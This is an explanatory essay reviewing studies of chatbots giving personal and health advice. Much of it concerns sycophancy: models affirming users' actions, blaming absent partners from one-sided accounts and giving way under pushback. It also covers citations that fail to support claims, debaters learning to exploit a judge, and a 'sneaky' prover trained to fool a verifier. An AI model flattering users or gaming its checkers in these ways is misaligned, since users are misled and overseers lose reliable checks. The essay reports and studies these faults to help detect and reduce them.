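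The chatbot has even less information. If 100 people sent it this exact message and the partner was losing interest in 60 of the cases, a reply that treated the loss of interest as certain would be wrong 40 times. A reply that called it the most likely of several explanations would be well calibrated, but the chatbot still couldn't tell the 60 cases from the other 40, because it would receive the same text each time. That would take more information, such as answers to questions about the partner's job or, better, a conversation with the partner.

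The user's account may also be slanted. People remember what hurt them and may leave out the remark that started a quarrel, without meaning to deceive anyone. The AI's reply can then fit everything the user wrote and still be wrong about what happened.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

If both partners described the same quarrel to a chatbot, and it told each that the other was mostly to blame, at least one reply would be wrong. Researchers can therefore learn something about accuracy from how often a chatbot sides with the user, even when they can't tell who was right.

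Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured this in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Among replies that clearly took a position on an action the user had taken or planned to take, they counted the share that affirmed the action. This method detects a kind of sycophancy that tests of factual agreement miss. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it has disagreed with the user's statement but validated the user.

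On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers used three sets of material:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, where people affirmed the action 39% of the time.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the author in 51% of cases.
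- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work. The models endorsed 47% of these.

The 49% seems to be an average of three percentage-point differences (48, 51 and 47), because the forum's rate was zero and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests, more than twice as many as people did.

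The forum's rate is zero only because of how the researchers chose the posts, and its voters had read just one side of each story. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, add that most of the human replies in the comparison came from Reddit, where users expect to argue. Cheng and colleagues report that their result held when they used paid online workers' judgements instead.

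Maier and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving people a live adviser. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5 and others with another participant. GPT-5.5 affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. The humans also rarely objected outright (3% of conversations), and differed mostly by taking no side more often. The researchers scored the conversations with instructions written by Cheng's team, so the two studies may share some measurement errors. But it now seems unlikely that the way people behave on Reddit explains the whole gap between AI and human advisers.

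### How affirmation changes a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of the person's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the model was sycophantic.

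| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, named source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Repair here meant apologising, taking the first step to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who used the disapproving model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who used the sycophantic one.

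People also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the sycophantic model 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A warm, human tone did not change the effect on their judgement, and neither did telling them that a person had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed person more. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things, which may partly explain their effect.

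The live chats show most clearly that personal advice can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Nobody knew who had been right in those conflicts, but the researchers had assigned the models at random, so the two groups should have included about the same number of people who had behaved badly. One group still came away a point more convinced of being in the right. That difference came from how the researchers had set up the model, so it was not evidence of who had been right.

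Because the experiments had no neutral model, it is less clear which model did more to shift people. Some of the gap may have come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, which would harm a person who really was in the right. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a test with 1,099 people. Two of the researchers, Cheng and Lee, had also led the earlier study. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had used a neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

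This weakens the claim that affirmation by itself distorts people's judgement, although blaming someone less is not the same as being willing to apologise. Another possible explanation is that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, which would give neutral and sycophantic models similar effects. Either way, a chatbot that stays neutral may do little to help a user who is in the wrong and doesn't know it.

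### Anthropic's study of its own chatbot

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 6% of these, people wanted guidance on what they should do in their own lives. Of the conversations seeking guidance, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

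An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to.

These rates are much lower than those Cheng and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different models and counted different things. Cheng's team counted every clear affirmation of a user's action, even when the action deserved it. Anthropic's grader checked for flattery out of proportion to the merits, reluctance to speak frankly and a tendency to give way under pressure. Neither figure is an error rate, because advice can be wrong without being sycophantic, or sycophantic and right by luck.

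Claude was sycophantic more often when people pushed back against it (18% of conversations) than when they did not (9%). People pushed back most often about relationships, in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. But the extra pushback can explain only a little of the high rate of sycophancy about relationships. If pushback had the same effect there as in general, the expected rate would be about 11% (0.21 × 18 + 0.79 × 9), well short of the actual 25%. Something else must also raise the rate, and the one-sided account is an obvious candidate.

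Anthropic used these findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It collected the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial relationship conversations around them. The model being trained wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

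Anthropic tested the result by taking real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and having the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell for other subjects. The company notes that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

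Most of these numbers come from one Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, grading other Claude models' conversations. Staff checked only a small subset by hand, from conversations users agreed to share. A grader from the same family may miss faults it shares with the models it grades.

Automated grading is still more promising here than it may seem. A grader that has read only the user's side can't determine whether the partner is at fault, but it can detect that "definitely gaslighting" is too strong a conclusion from a one-sided account. In personal advice, the fit between confidence and evidence is the only part of accuracy that people can judge from the conversation alone, so developers can train for it.

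A model that never changed its answer would score well on resisting pressure, but that could go too far, because users sometimes push back when they have remembered something important. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The older model changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 gave a better response, which was that the texts themselves were not clingy, but the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

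### Whether people follow the advice

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions at the end of a single session. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues asked people weeks later what they had done (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). The 2,302 participants were a representative sample of the UK population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

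Two to three weeks later, 75% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. About 60% of the hobby group said the same, which suggests that some people readily report following advice. When the model had personal details about the user, 78% reported following its advice, compared with 74% when it did not.

People should usually want more certainty before they act on high-stakes advice. The researchers used software to rate the stakes of each piece of advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people reported following advice with high or very high stakes, and the rate did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. However, few people in the trial received advice with very high stakes, so the results provide little evidence about decisions such as ending a marriage.

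A high rate of following advice also does not show overreliance, because the advice may have been good. The researchers had a second program screen every message and replace any that looked harmful. Without this screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. That is reassuring, but a harmless reply can still be wrong about the user's partner.

The advice had no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but by the follow-up both groups were roughly back where they had started. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being, but the same was true in the hobby group, so this may reflect the kind of person who follows advice. A few weeks may also be too short for a career change to show benefits, and many of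 these users will never get clear feedback on whether the advice was right.

Repeated use may have effects that one conversation does not. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which the user's plan might be unwise. Compared with people using the neutral chatbot, those using the sycophantic one felt more understood and said they intended more strongly to follow its advice. They also became slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

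### Flattered but not misled

In two experiments, sycophantic advice did not push people's decisions in the direction they were already leaning. In the lottery experiment, people rated GPT-5.5's advice as far more convincing than advice from a person, by 0.91 standard deviations, and noticed that it was more sycophantic. But the average donation to the charity was £25.80 among those who talked to GPT-5.5, £28.30 among those who talked to a person, and £30.40 among those who got no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

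This is probably because the model adapted its advice to what users already wanted to do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Advice that follows users' own inclinations can feel very convincing without changing their minds, so how convincing people find a reply is only a rough guide to whether it will change what they think.

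The other experiment, in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), is larger and covers many more decisions. Each of about 1,500 Americans received ten of 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to a chatbot that behaved like an ordinary commercial one, or talked to a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic.

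The ordinary chatbot was plainly biased towards the user. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the direction in which the person was leaning. If people took this at face value, those leaning towards a high number should have ended up higher and those leaning towards a low number lower. The researchers measured

change in the gap = effect of the chatbot on people leaning high − effect on people leaning low

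and found −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 standard deviations. Each group had moved towards the other, closing about a fifth of the gap between them. This surprised researchers in the field. Of 249 experts whom the authors surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. Users who expect a chatbot to favour whatever they propose can ignore its encouragement and still use its facts and counterarguments. On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. But people did not allow for extra flattery. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the user's leaning, and the two groups ended up about as far apart as they would have been without any advice.

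This is good evidence that sycophantic advice doesn't always make people more extreme, but it applies less well to quarrels. In the economic tasks, the user's opening message normally described the whole problem, so the chatbot could supply a fact or an argument that the user had missed. In a quarrel, the most important missing information is usually the other person's account, which the chatbot doesn't have. People also have more at stake in believing that they treated a friend well than in believing that they chose the right number of hours for a task. Cheng and colleagues did not compare an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot in real conflicts, which would be a useful experiment.

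The studies also differ on whether people want flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. But when Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one over the neutral or challenging one. These results may be consistent, because ordinary chatbots are already sycophantic and people may want about as much flattery as they already get. The reasons people gave are more relevant to accuracy. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

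### Advice with good reasons, bad reasons or none

A user who can't check a reading of someone's motives can still consider the reasons given for the advice. Research on moral dilemmas suggests that people do this only to a limited extent. *Justification optional*, published earlier as *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), describes an experiment in which 1,269 people judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. When ChatGPT's advice came with an argument, 70% of those advised to push thought it was right, compared with 27% of those advised not to. The percentages hardly changed when the advice came without an argument. The same was true when people thought the advice came from a human moral adviser.

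Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas, which people are more likely to ask a chatbot about than trolley problems. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. Some participants read advice to keep the promise and others read advice to take the money, and their judgements shifted towards the advice they read. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher.

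Their second study, with 490 people, tested whether a chatbot's bad record would make people less likely to follow its advice. Participants first asked a chatbot about everyday problems they chose themselves. The researchers had told the chatbot to give half of them useless advice. It told one person, who asked what to do about lazy teammates on a group project, to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. People gave this chatbot terrible ratings. When it then offered sensible-sounding advice on the laptop or a similar dilemma, they followed it as much as people whose chatbot had been helpful from the start.

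In the third study, the chatbot gave good reasons for its advice, no reasons or absurd ones. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, but absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

Users' own judgment gives them some protection, but only against obviously bad advice. Readers of health advice, for example, rejected a reply telling them to ignore recurring heartburn, while many accepted a more plausible mistake about headaches. In personal advice, the likely mistake is a sensible-sounding but wrong theory about someone who isn't there to object, and chatbots seldom give obviously absurd reasons for such a theory.

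### Compared with whom

Whether someone should take a chatbot's advice also depends on who else they could ask. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' answers with the best answers from an online crowd. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. The judges were 161 people who give advice at work, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, and they did not know who had written each reply.

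The judges ranked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above even the comment with the most votes. The models' lead grew when the judges considered which advice would help most over several months. GPT-4o, the older model, did slightly better than GPT-5 on most ratings, although the judges found it a little more sycophantic.

The judges rated how good the advice looked, and nobody followed it to see whether it worked, though people who advise others for a living should be harder to impress than the people asking. Length may have helped the models, since GPT-4o's replies to a subset of the posts averaged 191 words, compared with 113 for the top comments. When the researchers had an LLM revise the human comments, the judges preferred the revised versions, which were nearly three times as long as the originals. Self-discipline is also an easy subject for a chatbot because the person asking is the one who has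 to change, so there is usually no absent partner whose motives the chatbot could misread.

Many people have nobody to ask for personal advice. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on relationships and on mental and sexual health. Some used them because they had no friends who would understand or couldn't pay for a professional. One participant would have preferred "an actual therapist in all cases" but noted that the chatbot was free. Anthropic also found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

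The LGBTQ+ participants were about 10 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot for relationship advice. Some avoided chatbots because of sycophancy, and one worried that a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear" and so never questions a person's own behaviour. The survey was small and relied on paid volunteers, so it is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are.

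For people without other support, a chatbot's advice should be compared with the advice they could otherwise get, rather than with a wise friend's. One participant in a rural, religious area was wondering whether she might be non-binary, and expected less biased information from a chatbot than from anyone she knew. She may well have been right, since even a chatbot that tends to side with the user could be more accurate on that question than neighbours who had made up their minds before she asked. Relying on it would be riskier in a quarrel with one of those neighbours, because she would have nobody to tell her how the neighbour saw it.

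## What helps users tell good advice from bad

A remedy helps a reader tell good advice from bad only if it affects right and wrong answers differently. Proposed remedies may change the answer, the evidence that comes with it, what the reader does, or how developers train the model.

### Stated uncertainty

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were better at judging whether answers were right when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. This worked because the models were usually more confident when they were right. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) instead assigned confidence labels regardless of whether the answer was right. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most people also saw a label indicating high or low confidence,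 such as "85%" or "30%".

People shown a confidence label rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. They also rated answers labelled high confidence 3.77 and those labelled low confidence 3.62, so a meaningless label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The high-confidence label raised ratings for wrong answers as well as right ones. A chatbot that is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers would gain undeserved trust from such labels.

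Readers also disagree about what a confidence score means. Of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to.

### Declining to answer

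A model can help even a reader who believes every answer by declining questions it would get wrong. Suppose a model would answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, but it declines ten, six of which it would have gotten wrong. Only four of its remaining 90 answers are wrong, so its accuracy rises from 90% to about 96%, though the reader loses four correct answers. If the model declined ten questions at random, its accuracy would stay at about 90%.

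People may treat an adviser differently once it has declined to help. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

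For 242 of the participants, the AI showed only "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle of the experiment. The researchers had told them in the instructions that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial, but they chose the two decisions at random. The other 213 people received advice every time. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended to everyone a good option that they had not chosen, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to it.

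| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who switched | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants who switched | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental effort reported by self-rated experts (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental effort reported by other participants (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. The difference between the two groups' responses is probably not due to chance, although the 5-point fall among the other participants could be. How skilled people think they are seems to matter more than how skilled they are, because the accuracy of their first choices did not predict how they responded.

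Sometimes declining to give advice helped mainly by keeping the experts from losing interest in it. When their own first choice was poor, experts in the two conditions switched about equally often at the start (61% and 57%). Later, those whose AI had sometimes declined switched 67% of the time, compared with 41% for those who received advice every time. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people grow tired of weighing advice against their own opinions. However, they estimate that lower mental effort raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so it explains little of the 15-point difference.

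The experiment does not show whether declining helps people reject bad advice, because all the advice was good. With a less accurate model, experts' greater willingness to follow advice could increase overreliance. A model that declines mainly helps people without domain expertise by giving them fewer wrong answers. If the 5-point fall is real, they would lose about five good recommendations in every hundred. With an error-prone model, declining the right questions could spare them more wrong answers than that.

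### Cited sources

A citation lets readers check whether the cited page supports a claim, which is often easier than judging the claim itself. For example, a reader without medical training can check whether a leaflet gives a dose of 100 mg. But this only works if the citations are accurate and readers open them.

Liu, Zhang and Liang found in 2023 that AI search engines often made claims that their cited sources did not support, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026). Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations.

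More recent systems cite real pages on the right subject, but the pages often do not support the claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with citations and used an LLM to check them. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, yet the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for one model and from 80% to 58% for another.

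These figures may be too pessimistic. The checker counted a claim as unsupported if it was uncertain, and it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Other tests give different results. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 68% for three AI search engines, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which systems scored 78% to 94%.

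Few readers would notice these errors, because they rarely open the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on about 12% of the references from ChatGPT, the chatbot whose references they used most, but were mostly satisfied with the answers. People describe themselves as more careful. In a survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they checked chatbot answers at least some of the time.

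Readers do better to open the one or two sources behind the claim that would change their decision than to check citations at random. If 40 of 100 citations do not support their claims, a reader who opens ten at random will find about four of the bad ones and miss about 36, and all 100 may still make the answer look well researched.

Even accurate citations cannot show that an answer has weighed the facts correctly, which was the problem with the reply to the asthma patient.

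### Disclaimers and deciding first

A disclaimer that appears on every answer cannot help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the correct and incorrect drug doses both came with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional. Denecke and Gabarron's survey could not isolate the effect of disclaimers. A disclaimer could still prevent harm if it led people to consult a professional before making a risky decision.

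Another proposal is that people write down their own answer before they see the chatbot's, so that any disagreement is obvious. Participants in the finance experiment did this for every decision, but those who did not consider themselves experts still switched to the AI's option about 70% of the time.

Answering before consulting the AI also gave limited protection in Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. People judged whether a claim about COVID-19 was true, then talked to an AI that argued for a randomly assigned side. About 51% of those who had been right gave up their correct answer when the AI argued against it, while 75% of those who had been wrong changed their minds when the AI argued for the truth. Neither study included people who consulted the AI without answering first, so neither shows how much answering first helped. It probably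 helps least when the first answer is a guess, because the user then has little reason to prefer it to the chatbot's.

### Hearing both sides

Readers who cannot find the weak point in an argument may recognise it when an opponent points it out. In a *debate*, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Three studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time.

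| Study | Subject | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Stories that only the AI could read | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | Claims about COVID-19 | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Little-known science and technology | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied how persuasive the models were and used another LLM as the judge. More persuasive models made the judge more accurate when two of them argued for opposing answers, but less accurate when one advised it alone. Persuasiveness can therefore be useful when the adviser has an opponent, at least when both sides can quote from the same text and a program confirms that the quotations are real.

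Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar field is more like the participants in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. There was no hidden text to quote from, and about half of the participants started with a false belief. Debate improved their accuracy considerably, but only to 58% on questions with two options, where guessing would give 50%.

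Debate also made people's confidence more accurate, but still only slightly better than always saying "50%", which gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a conversation with one adviser.

These comparisons favour debate because the single adviser was wrong half the time. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, its users would do better to accept its answers than to judge debates with 58% or even 88% accuracy, because one side of a debate always argues for the wrong answer. Opposing arguments are more useful when a user already has a reason to doubt the answer, or when the chatbot has been told only one side of a dispute.

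### A second model as critic

A second opinion from another model is worth less the more errors the two models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with a standard formula. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

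Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a better one accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims, so the weaker model rejects nine out of ten that the better model accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, and the weaker model catches only about half of the better model's errors.

Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly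 on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different answer.

Choosing a critic from another company may not stop both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but that pairs from different families accepted almost as many of the same false claims (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method of reading the models' judgements, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The critic's accuracy seems to matter more than whether it differs from the first model, although Wu and colleagues found a slight advantage in having a different model review medical answers.

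When two models disagree, a reader who does not know the field can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which one. That is still a good reason to ask a professional. Agreement is less informative, because *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

Gorbett and colleagues also used a check that requires no knowledge of the subject. They asked models about a claim and its opposite separately. If a model agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, one of its answers must be wrong. A patient could ask in one chat whether it is safe to wait two days and in another whether it is dangerous. Contradictory replies would reveal a problem, but consistent replies could still both be wrong.

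### Training models to give answers that others can check

Developers can also reward a model for answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes.

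They then trained two models together. A small model, the *verifier*, learned to recognise correct solutions. A larger model, the *prover*, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the process repeated. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge.

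This method rewards answers that convince a checker trained on deliberate deceptions, so it should reward plausible errors less than ordinary RLHF does. However, it lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They avoided this loss by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time and the originals 57.0%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten versions easier to judge.

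Developers can also use debates to train models. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another 2026 study found that debate training reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

Both studies of checkable answers used mathematics problems with known solutions. Personal questions have no such solutions, so training for personal advice has to target other faults, such as sycophancy.

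OpenAI and Anthropic also publish guidelines that say their models should be honest about uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks possible replies from a "confident right answer" at the top to a "confident wrong answer" at the bottom, with giving no answer in the middle. By contrast, the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says it should be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". These are goals for the models' behaviour, and a model can meet them only to the extent that its confidence reflects its accuracy.

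### A worked health question

Warren and colleagues asked about the recommended dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, and showed people one of two answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dose | 100 mg twice a day | 500 mg twice a day |
| Usual dose | 200–400 mg twice a day | 1,000–2,000 mg twice a day |
| Highest dose for some patients | 1,200–2,400 mg a day | 5,000–7,400 mg a day |
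| Final advice | Consult a healthcare professional | Consult a healthcare professional |

Answer A is correct. Apart from the numbers, the two answers have the same wording, so the style gives no clue.

A lay user can check the numbers. The leaflet in the box gives the usual doses, the pharmacy label gives the patient's own dose, and a pharmacist can explain any difference. Arithmetic also casts doubt on Answer B, because 7,400 mg would mean taking 74 of the 100 mg tablets a day. But this calculation would not catch a smaller error, such as a starting dose of 200 mg, which sounds just as reasonable as 100 mg.

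The user cannot easily check whether the drug is suitable for them. According to both answers, the dose depends on the patient's response, but a patient may not know which blood pressure reading or side effect should lead to a change in dose. Both answers also omit that labetalol can be dangerous for people with asthma, so someone who confirmed every number in Answer A could still miss this risk.

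A better answer would give the usual starting dose of labetalol and show where to find it in the leaflet. It would tell patients to follow their own prescription if it differs, and to ask the pharmacist about the difference before changing anything. It would then ask about asthma, heart problems and other medicines, and explain that these could make the drug unsafe. If the patient mentioned asthma, it would tell them to ask the prescriber or pharmacist, before taking the first tablet, "I have asthma. Is labetalol safe for me?"
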